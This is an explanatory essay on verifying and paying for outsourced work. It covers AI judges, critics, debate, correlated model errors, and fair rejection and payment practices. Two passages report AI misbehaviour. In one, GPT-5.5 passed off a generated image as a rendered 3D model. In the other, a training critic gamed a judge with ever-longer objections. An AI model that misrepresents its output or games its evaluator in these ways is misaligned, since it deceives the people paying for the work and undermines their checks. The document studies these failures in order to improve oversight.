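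An expert who judges the work should earn the same fee whatever the verdict, and should not expect to get the job if the worker fails. The requester also needs some evidence that the expert is competent. Asking the expert to judge a few pieces of work whose quality is already known is more informative than reading a CV.

### Showing people evidence or verdicts

An AI assistant can help a non-expert check facts, but the kind of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), another Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people on Prolific to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, for which the researchers had reliable verdicts to compare against. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority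 votes.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as a measure of its confidence. That share was 62% or less for 280 sentences. On these, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving only those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

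Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output for these harder sentences. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time, and no other kind of help clearly improved accuracy.

The groups that saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were up to 86% correct when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than people without help, because they tended to follow it. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Majority votes from people who had seen quotations brought accuracy on the full set of sentences to 91.3%.

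The benefit did not last. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, the accuracy of individuals without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A requester using such an assistant should ask for the sources first and form an opinion before looking at the verdict. It is also worth checking occasionally whether the assistant still helps.

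### Asking a critic to find faults

A critic is a second worker or AI system that looks for faults in the first one's work. The requester then has to check only the faults that the critic names, which is often much easier than judging the whole work. For example, one input that makes a program give a wrong result proves that the program is faulty, even to a requester who can't read the code.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model solved each problem, and a weaker one judged the solution. In one version, the judge read only the solver's defence of its answer, and in the other it also read a critic's opinion.

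The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps if two conditions hold: the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that showed no benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at judging solutions, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had another opinion to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a requester can test both conditions on work of known quality before relying on a critic.

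Letting the solver and the critic reply to each other did not improve the verdicts further. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, so the requester can usually skip a longer exchange.

Critics also find fault with sound work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make an AI reviewer more likely to criticise correct code. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this.

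With the limit, adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer during training. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the official answers. But the limit also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. A requester could first ask for the most serious fault, described in a few sentences with instructions for reproducing it, and then ask for more detail if the fault is real.

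### Having two sides argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The idea is that a lie should be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of this kind, with 507 non-experts, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words.

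Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so people who had read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only about 9 points ahead.

Groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when each member judged the debate separately and the researchers combined the verdicts, giving more weight to confident people. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. Participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so a requester could treat low confidence as a reason to pay for an expert.

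AI judges gained less. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Carro and colleagues found no clear change for the other AI judges without an assigned belief. Expanding a panel from three AI judges to seven didn't help either.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people who began with mainstream views, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. But when Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing cases about the same sentence, accuracy did not improve, perhaps partly because the cases included no rebuttals of each other.

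Debate may help partly because the debaters find evidence, not just because they argue. Elasky and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments debate's advantage was clearest when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and weaker when the judge could see it. If so, debate should be more useful to a requester who has no time to read a 2,000-page file than to one who has read it and doesn't understand it.

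A requester who tries a debate should use equally capable systems, give them the same word limit and have them write at the same time, because going second can be an advantage. The debate will reveal a fault in the work only if at least one side can find it and explain it in terms the requester can check.

### An AI judge meets better workers

An AI judge decides for itself whether the work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects people normally judge. The AI judge opened the professional's work and the AI worker's in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the latter. The Center set its acceptance threshold using work by four earlier AI systems, so that it accepted about the same share as people had. It then tried the judge on two newer systems:

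| Work by | Human acceptance rate | AI judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Of the 240 projects, people accepted GPT-5.5's work on 15 and the AI judge accepted it on 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 good pieces, the judge also accepted 28 of the 225 bad ones, or 12%. It had accepted no more than about 3% of the earlier systems' bad work. The newer systems' failures probably looked better, so more of them passed the threshold.

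GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom looked good, but it came from an image generator instead of the crude 3D model it was meant to show. Nobody could discover this from the picture alone. The judge had to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect the room's geometry. Current AI agents are still poor at operating such software, so an AI judge can miss a fault for the same reason that the AI worker could not do the job. A requester can prevent this trick by asking for the model and the camera settings and rendering the picture again from them.

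The judge was much better at comparing systems. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order, and it placed both new systems well above the earlier ones. A requester could have used the judge to choose which worker to try first, but not to decide which work to pay for, because most of the work it accepted was bad.

OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. *GDPval* reports that the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other.

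AI judges tend to do better with narrow questions. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), an AI judge deciding whether programs broke explicit requirements matched the majority of human reviewers 85.2% of the time. Its kappa was 0.71, so the agreement was well above chance. The Remote Labor Index shows that a judge can do this well on today's work and still fail on work from a new worker.

### Why a judge may share the worker's errors

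An AI judge without an answer key tends to approve answers it would have given. A judge from the same model family as the worker probably shares its training data and much of its design, so the two often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For two closely related models from Meta, the figure was 97%.

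Suppose the judge would itself get half of the questions wrong that the worker gets wrong. If the two pick their wrong answers at random, the judge approves 17% of the worker's errors. If their wrong answers match at the average rate that Kim and colleagues found, it approves 30%, and at the rate for the two Meta models, it approves almost half.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge and found that both made errors in the same places.

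Shared errors also limit what a panel of AI judges can add. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For these ten judges it gives about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be worth only 4.6 independent ones, so the requester would do better to spend the money on a few human verdicts.

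Not every study finds a family bias. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared scores from a DeepSeek judge and a Gemini judge. The DeepSeek judge gave higher scores, by almost the same margin whether or not the work came from a DeepSeek model. This is evidence against favouritism by that judge, but it doesn't rule out shared errors, because a mistake that both judges overlooked would not change the margin between them.

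### Using an AI judge safely

The requester should have people judge a random sample of the current workers' output and compare their verdicts with the AI judge's. The comparison shows what fractions of good and bad work the AI judge accepts. The formula for correcting human reviewers' acceptance rates also works for AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a margin of error that also allows for the limited size of the human-judged sample.

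The sample has to come from the current workers because the judge's error rates can change. Suppose the Remote Labor Index judge accepted 90% of good work. Its overall acceptance rate of 3.3% on the earlier systems would then mean that it accepted only about 0.3% of their bad work. Correcting GPT-5.5's 17.9% with those two rates gives 19.6%, which is even further from the human figure of 6.25%. The requester therefore needs new human verdicts whenever a worker switches to a new model, and after workers have had many chances to learn what the judge accepts.

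Until a recent sample shows that the judge's acceptances are reliable, the requester should use the judge only to rank work or to decide what people review first. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, people could have reviewed the 43 projects it accepted and a sample of the 197 it rejected, instead of all 240. But if they had checked 40 of the rejected projects at random and found nothing good, the judge could still have missed as many as 15 good projects, the same number that people accepted in total. When good work is this rare, a small sample of rejections can't rule out that the judge is rejecting much of it.

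For individual items, the requester can run the judge several times and send the work to a person whenever the verdicts differ, as in the fact-checking study. A judge can make the same mistake every time, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the verdict is correct.

### The library checks records instead of code

In the invented example, the worker sends the corrected program with a 30-page explanation of its matching method. The library's programmer could recognise a stored list of answers but does not know enough statistics to say whether the method is sound. The librarians can't read the code.

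Librarians don't need to judge the program, because the library is buying merged records, which any librarian can check. The worker's log shows the two original records for each merge and the details that the program treated as matching. The programmer also writes a short comparison of the old and new catalogues to confirm that every shelf location and note is still there and that no record outside the log has changed.

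The library then asks an AI system to rank the roughly 9,600 merges from most to least doubtful. It chooses a system that was not made by the company whose model the worker used to write the program. The library first tests the system on the 30 pamphlet pairs that staff have already settled. Of the 15 pairs that only look alike, 12 are among the 15 that the system ranks as most doubtful. That is accurate enough to choose which merges a librarian should check, but not to undo merges automatically.

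A librarian spends a little over three hours checking the 100 most doubtful merges and finds nine errors. Most of them join a novel to a study guide about it. Staff undo all nine merges, but the library does not use them to estimate how often the program is wrong, because the AI system picked those merges for being doubtful. It still uses its random sample to decide whether 99% of the merges are correct.

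These checks cover only the current catalogue. If the library wanted to run the program every night on new records, it would also need to know how the program handles records unlike today's and would have to pay someone who understands the method to review the code.

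## Accepting, rejecting and paying

After checking the work, the requester decides whether to accept it and pay for it. Until this stage only the worker has had a reason to cheat, but now the requester has one too. If a company rejects a translation it ordered for $200, it keeps the money, and often nothing stops it from using the translation anyway.

Honest requesters can also treat workers unfairly. People often realize what they forgot to ask for when they see the finished work, and they may persuade themselves that the criterion covered it all along. If the translation meets the published criterion but the company now wants a friendlier tone, it should pay the $200 and order the change separately. Otherwise the worker bears the cost of the company's mistake in writing the criterion.

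### John Harrison and the Board of Longitude

A well-known dispute over changed criteria concerns the British longitude reward of 1714. The Act offered £10,000 for a method that found a ship's longitude to within one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, according to an extract transcribed by Royal Museums Greenwich. Half the money was for a method that worked within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half depended on a voyage to the West Indies. Commissioners would judge the methods, and *The Longitude Reward* says they were later called the Board of Longitude.

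An accurate clock could solve the problem because the Earth turns one degree every four minutes. A navigator who knows the time at the home port can compare it with local time, worked out from the sun, and convert the difference into longitude. To earn the full reward, a clock had to be within two minutes of the correct time at the end of the voyage. On a six-week crossing, that allows an error of about three seconds a day.

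The clockmaker John Harrison worked on this for decades before he built a large watch that was accurate enough. It went to the West Indies in 1761 and 1764, and History of Information reports that it stayed well within the limit both times. Harrison and the Board argued about the testing, but after the 1764 voyage everyone agreed that the watch had met the £20,000 standard, according to Oxford University Press (2017).

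The Board still did not pay the full reward. It wanted to know whether Harrison could explain the watch to other makers, and whether they could make copies in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. In 1765 Parliament passed an Act granting Harrison half of the £20,000 for explaining the watch and the other half once copies had proved as good. He took the watch apart in front of a committee that year and received the first half.

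Harrison never satisfied the Board that he had earned the rest of his reward. He appealed to King George III, and Parliament voted him £8,750 in 1773. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* treats this as the second half of his reward, although the Board had not agreed to it. The following year, another Act cut the rewards and tightened the criteria for later inventors, according to a history of the Board by Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025).

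Harrison had a strong case. The 1714 Act set a single voyage as the test, and his watch had passed it before the 1765 Act required copies. He also faced a judge with a rival interest, Nevil Maskelyne, who joined the Board as Astronomer Royal in 1765 and had worked on finding longitude from the position of the moon.

The Board had a case too, because the 1714 Act also asked for a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and a single watch that only one elderly man could make would not help a fleet. According to Oxford University Press, the Board feared a very public failure if it paid out and the longitude problem remained unsolved. The demand for an explanation was also not entirely new. In 1763, the year before the agreed test, Great Britain passed *An Act for the encouragement of John Harrison*, which aimed to get him to publish his invention.

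In *two books about longitude*, Oikofuge regrets that the popular version of the story has become standard. In that version, Maskelyne dishonestly kept Harrison from his prize and persuaded the Board and the government to keep changing the rules.

The Board's worry was reasonable, but the fair time to act on it was before the voyage. More voyages could only have shown whether this watch was reliable, so the Board needed copies to find out whether other people could make one. Parliament could have required both a voyage and copies from the start, just as Netflix told contestants in advance that a winner would have to hand over code and a full description. Once Harrison had passed the stated test, Parliament could have paid him and offered a separate reward for the first good copies. That would have cost more because of how Parliament had worded the 1714 Act.

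### Rejection on three platforms

On Mechanical Turk, the requester alone decided whether to reject an answer. Amazon's terms gave requesters the rights to the work even if they rejected it, and Amazon did not settle disputes over payment. A worker who objected could only write to the requester asking them to reconsider.

Workers responded by rating requesters on Turkopticon, a website and browser extension created by the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman. They rated pay, promptness, fairness and communication, and could see the ratings while choosing tasks. The ratings helped workers avoid bad requesters but did not recover lost pay.

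Unfair rejections also harm other requesters. *Rejection Design for Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Hu and Zhao, 2025) cites research on Mechanical Turk suggesting that rejection may lead workers to avoid new requesters and choose only low-risk tasks.

Prolific gives requesters less freedom to reject work. Its rules list acceptable grounds, such as failed attention checks or an implausibly fast completion time, and the requester has to tell the participant which one applies. The requester can also invite the participant to withdraw the submission. The participant then isn't paid, but their record isn't damaged. A participant who thinks a rejection is unfair can ask Prolific to review it.

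For fixed-price jobs on Upwork, the client deposits the money before the freelancer starts, so refusing to approve the work does not automatically return the deposit. The client can ask for changes, but if the client does nothing for 14 days after delivery, Upwork releases the money to the freelancer. Upwork also offers mediation, in which a third person helps the client and freelancer agree. If that fails, they can pay for arbitration, in which an outsider decides.

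These differences partly reflect the size of the jobs. It can be worth a day of a freelancer's time to dispute a missing $2,000 payment, but it was not worth a Mechanical Turk worker's time to dispute the loss of five cents. However, a requester who wrongly rejected 10,000 five-cent answers kept $500, even though no single worker lost enough to justify a dispute.

### Whose satisfaction counts

Some contracts say that the client will pay only if "satisfied" with the work. American courts interpret such clauses in two ways. One is as a personal satisfaction clause, which lets the client refuse work that most people would accept, as long as the dissatisfaction is honest. In *Gibson v. Cranage*, a Michigan case from 1878, a father ordered an enlarged portrait of his dead daughter, agreeing to pay only if he liked it. He didn't like it, and the court ruled that he did not have to pay.

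Under a reasonable satisfaction clause, the client has to pay if a reasonable person in the same position would be satisfied. Courts usually prefer to read a satisfaction clause this way when the work has a practical purpose and an outsider can judge it. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors' representative rejected the aluminium walls of a factory because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight. The contract gave the owner the final decision on artistic effect. The court concluded that the parties probably hadn't meant this to cover a factory wall that was otherwise sound, and ruled for the company that had put up the walls.

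Even when acceptance depends on the client's personal satisfaction, the client can't reject work for any reason. They must actually be dissatisfied with it, so they can't refuse a logo because a cousin has offered to draw one for free. Courts are also likely to doubt that a client was dissatisfied if they never opened the file, or if they rejected the logo and then printed it on their shop sign.

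Few designers will go to court over $200, so the wording matters mainly because designers use it to judge the risk they are taking. A requester who wants the right to refuse work on taste alone should say so in advance and expect to pay more or offer a fee for rejected designs.

### Charging requesters for each rejection

According to Hu and Zhao, many platforms refund requesters in full for rejected work but make them accept a minimum share of submissions. They argue that a platform should drop the minimum and charge a fee for each rejection.

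In one model, a requester accepts the best submissions from a crowd, up to a fixed number, and pays each of those workers the same amount and the others nothing. Workers differ in ability, and a more able worker can reach the same quality with less effort. Each worker knows their own ability and how ability varies across the crowd, but not how able any other worker is. Workers choose how much effort to put in before they know whose work will be accepted.

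Suppose the requester announces that it will accept 40% of a very large crowd. Workers below the top 40% can tell that they will probably lose, so they make almost no effort. A worker who only just belongs to the top 40% will put in effort worth nearly the whole payment to stay there. Abler workers match that quality at less cost to themselves, and gain nothing by exceeding it. The quality of the accepted work is therefore

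quality = *w* × *S* × (1 − *p*)

where *w* is the payment, *S* is the ability of the best worker and *p* is the share of submissions accepted. If the requester accepts everything, *p* is 1 and the quality is zero, because workers get paid whatever they send.

The requester then chooses the payment and the acceptance rate. Hu and Zhao assume that better quality is worth more to the requester, but that each further improvement adds less. If *f* is the fee for each rejection, the best choices are

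*p* = 2√(*f* / *S*) and *w* = *S*(1 − *p*) / 4

as long as *f* is less than *S*/4. Here are some results with *S* = 16, in arbitrary units of money:

| Fee per rejection | Share accepted | Payment for accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10% | 3.60 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 3.00 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 4.00 or more | 100% | 0 |

If the platform charges the requester only a tiny fee, the requester recruits a huge crowd and rejects nearly everyone. A minimum acceptance rate limits this, but the requester always rejects as many workers as the minimum allows, such as 20% when it is 80%, because the threat of rejection improves the work and costs the requester nothing. The platform pays to recruit those workers and handle their complaints. Hu and Zhao show that if the fee equals these two costs, the requester chooses the same payment and acceptance rate as a single company that owned both the platform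 and the requester's business.

The model assumes that the requester always ranks submissions correctly, but checks can go wrong. Suppose careful work costs a worker $6 in effort, careless work costs nothing, and the job pays $10. If the requester accepts all the careful work and none of the careless work, a careful worker gains $4 and a careless one gains nothing. But if the requester accepts 80% of careful work and 30% of careless work, a careful worker gains $2 on average and a careless one gains $3, so the threat of rejection no longer makes careful work the better choice.

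In the model, correct ranking also keeps the harm to rejected workers small, because in a large crowd they can foresee the rejection and put in little effort. In practice, a worker may lose several days' pay if the requester misjudges good work.

Hu and Zhao say their design benefits the platform, the requester and the workers. But they compare it with a case where the requester accepts everything, pays nothing and gets worthless work, so workers can hardly do worse. The requester's overall gain is zero in both cases, because the model has only one platform, which sets its charges to take the whole surplus.

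A small fee doesn't prevent a requester from stealing work either. If the job pays $10 and the fee is $1, a requester who rejects the work and uses it anyway still saves $9. Hu and Zhao acknowledge that they left out this kind of theft, along with reputations that build up over time and the chance to resubmit.

Most importantly, the requester in the model promises to accept a set number of submissions, as in a contest, rather than every submission that meets a standard. If a requester publishes a success criterion and 90% of submissions meet it, accepting only the best half would break the requester's promise.

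A fee is still a sensible way to make requesters think before they reject work. It would protect workers better if part of it went to those who later proved that their rejected work was sound.

### Making careful work pay

For a series of similar jobs, a requester can pay promptly and audit a random selection afterwards. A worker who cares only about money will do careful work if

audit chance × detection rate × loss if caught > saving from careless work

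Suppose the job pays $10, and a worker saves $6 worth of time by doing it carelessly. An audit detects careless work 80% of the time, and a worker who is caught loses the $10. The audit chance then has to be more than

6 / (0.8 × 10) = 75%

If being caught also costs the worker $50 in future earnings, the worker's total loss is $60, and auditing just over 12.5% of the jobs is enough. At $4 an audit, the average cost of auditing falls from $3 a job to about 50 cents.

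This is one reason platforms keep approval ratings, but the threat deters only workers who have something to lose. A person who can abandon an account and open another loses only the $10. The requester can therefore audit at least three quarters of a newcomer's jobs and reduce the rate as the worker builds up a record. If workers can predict which jobs the requester will audit, they need to be careful only on those.

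So far the calculation assumes that an audit never fails careful work. If it sometimes does, careful workers also risk the penalty, and the detection rate in the formula becomes

share of careless work that fails − share of careful work that fails

If 5% of careful work fails, the required audit rate rises from 75% to 80%. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. At that failure rate, the required audit rate would be 125%, so even auditing every job would not make careful work pay.

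Adding the $50 in lost future earnings brings the required rate down to 21%. But careful workers would then lose an average of $4 to mistaken audits on each $10 job. A requester should therefore make audits more accurate before making penalties harsher, and have a second person confirm a failure before it affects a worker's record.

### Floods of cheap submissions

An open call with a large reward attracts people who have only a small chance of success if submitting is cheap enough. Ignoring any other costs, it pays to submit when the chance of success is greater than

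cost of submitting / reward

If a security report takes $100 worth of work and the reward is $500, a person needs a 20% chance of being right to break even. If an AI system can write a plausible report for 50 cents, a 0.1% chance is enough.

The effort a requester needs to read a report hasn't fallen nearly as much. Suppose a project can read 40 reports a week and receives 40, of which 10 describe real flaws. If 360 worthless reports also arrive and the project reads 40 at random, it will find only one of the 10 real flaws on average. Leaving the other nine reports unread harms the project as much as rejecting them would.

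The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because it received so many invalid reports. By its lead developer's count, fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability. After curl stopped paying, reports came in faster than before, but the confirmed share recovered to about 15%. Removing the reward may have discouraged speculative reports. That can't explain the whole increase, though, because AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws over the same months. The continued flow of reports also shows that money was not people's only reason for sending them.

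Other software projects receive unwanted code instead of unwanted reports. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for proposed changes that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. Maintainers marked 13 of the changes submitted in September 2025 and 335 of those submitted in July 2026. They accepted 11 of the 1,786 and closed half of the rest within about six and a half hours.

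Some of the maintainers' reasons were easy for anyone to check, such as that the program no longer built, the author had supplied no evidence of testing, or the change broke the project's rules on AI. Others were closer to guesses, as in the 117 cases where the maintainer said only that the change looked AI-generated. In 439 cases, about a quarter, the maintainer gave no reason. Two projects accounted for 339 of these.

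Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases. This might mean that most of the decisions were right, or that people don't argue over something an AI system wrote for them in a minute. Raskin and colleagues started from changes that maintainers had already marked, so they could not measure how much sound work the maintainers dismissed. They also missed projects that deal with such changes without using the same terms, so their count is a lower limit.

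Maintainers say they do not reject work just because AI wrote it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with an explanation and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions about it and maintain the code later. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

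However, reviewers did say they were stricter with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports other answers from the same survey, in which 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They may not be stricter in practice. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers judged code labelled as human-written or AI-written, and the label had no detectable effect on what they accepted.

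Screening is hardest on newcomers, who have no track record. As AI-written contributions increased, the acceptance rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below the level predicted from earlier trends, according to research cited by Rahman and colleagues. In an older survey of contributors whose changes had been rejected, about 30% said the rejection had discouraged them from contributing. A project that rejects work from unfamiliar people without reviewing it saves time now but may have fewer maintainers later.

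A requester can reduce this harm by asking for something that takes an honest person a few minutes and is quick to check, such as steps that reproduce a security flaw. The requester can also limit each new account to one unread submission at a time. Somebody still needs to recheck a random sample of the rejected submissions.

### Asking for a deposit

A requester can also make worthless submissions expensive. In the $500 example, a report that costs 50 cents to produce and has a 1% chance of being valid gains its sender $4.50 on average. Suppose the requester asks for a deposit and returns it only if the report is valid. The sender's average gain is then

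chance valid × reward − cost − chance invalid × deposit

With a 1% chance of being right, the expected gain is $5 − $0.50 − 0.99 × deposit, so a deposit above about $4.55 makes the report not worth sending. A careful researcher with a 50% chance of being right expects to gain $249.50 without a deposit. The $4.55 deposit reduces that by less than $2.28, or about 1%.

The right deposit depends on how often cheap reports are valid. If AI systems improve until one cheap report in fifty is valid, the deposit has to be above $9.69 to stop these reports. But the requester may no longer want to stop them, since some would identify real flaws. It makes more sense to set the deposit at the cost of reading an invalid report. If that is $30, a report is worth sending only if its chance of being valid is above about 6%, and the deposit on each invalid report covers the cost of reviewing it.

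Deposits exclude some people who would have written good reports. To a student in a poor country, $30 may be several days' income, and some people have no bank card that the platform accepts. Newcomers may also underestimate their chances or doubt that the requester will return the money. The calculation is based only on averages, but someone who has only $30 in the bank can't afford to risk it, even at good odds.

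The requester could waive the deposit for anyone with an accepted submission, and give newcomers one free attempt. But people who can open many accounts will get a free attempt with each one. The requester could instead let an established contributor vouch for a newcomer, although this favours newcomers who already know one.

A deposit also gives the requester a new reason to reject good work. If the requester keeps the deposits on rejected reports, it earns $30 from each rejection on top of the $500 it saves, so lost deposits should go to the platform or a charity. It is also fairer to return the deposit to someone who made an honest mistake and showed their work, and to withhold it only when the report had no real basis.

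### From acceptance to appeal

When the results of the checks come in, the requester can work through the possible decisions in this order:

1. **Accept** the work if it meets every published requirement, even if it falls short on a preference or the requester now wishes they had asked for more. Pay on the promised date.
2. **Ask for a revision** if the worker can probably fix the faults. List all the known faults at once, with the requirement that each one breaks, and set a deadline. If the requester adds faults that it could have listed the first time, the worker may never finish.
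3. **Pay in part** if some of the work is usable and the published terms set a price for it, or the worker agrees to one. The requester should not use the rest.
4. **Reject with reasons** if none of these options fits. Name the failed requirement, give evidence that the worker can check, and do not use any of the work.
5. **Offer an appeal** to a third party who gets the dated criterion, the submission and both sides' reasons. This person's fee should be the same whatever the decision.

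The third party hearing an appeal should decide only whether the work met the published criterion, without trying to improve the criterion. If the wording allows two reasonable interpretations, the worker should get the benefit of the doubt, because the requester chose the words.

Somebody also has to pay for the appeal. Suppose it costs $40 and the loser pays. A worker owed $200 gains on average by appealing if the chance of winning is more than one in six. For a 50-cent job, the chance would have to be almost 99%, so hardly anyone would appeal.

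For tiny tasks, it is often better to pay for doubtful answers and leave them out of the results. If a researcher pays 500 people $1.50 each and doubts the answers of 20, paying those 20 costs $30, while investigating each case for ten minutes would take more than three hours. The researcher can save rejection for clear fraud and need not invite the workers who gave doubtful answers again.

### The library finds one requirement unmet

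In the invented example, the library has promised $12,000 for a program that meets both requirements. It runs the corrected program on the hidden list of 208 duplicate pairs, and the program again misses four. The library allowed five, so the program meets the requirement to find at least 95% of the duplicates.

The new random sample of 473 merges contains ten errors, and the library allowed only one. At that rate, 2.1%, about 200 of the 9,600 merges are wrong. Fixing them would take about 100 hours, twice what the library had set aside. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a program that gets 99% of its merges right would produce ten or more errors in such a sample only about 2% of the time.

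The library can't accept the program as it stands. It already has the log, so it could load the merges into its catalogue anyway and refuse to pay, but its published terms allow it to use the merges only if it pays for them.

The terms also allow two revisions, and the worker used one to fix the pamphlet errors. The library sends back all ten errors with reasons. Seven join a novel to a study guide about it. The worker disputes two of the other three, so a cataloguer from another library compares the books and agrees with the worker about one. That leaves nine errors, still too many.

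The worker changes the program so that it no longer merges novels with study guides. The library draws another random sample of 473 merges and finds one error. The stricter program now misses five of the 208 known duplicates, which is still within the limit. It meets both requirements, so the library pays the $12,000.

If the last revision had failed, the library would have paid $4,000 under the terms to use the log as a list of suggested merges. Staff would have needed about 320 hours to check all the suggestions, still much less time than finding and merging the duplicates by hand. The library would not have allowed a third revision, because a program that falls just short has another 5% chance of passing by luck each time it is tested on a new sample.
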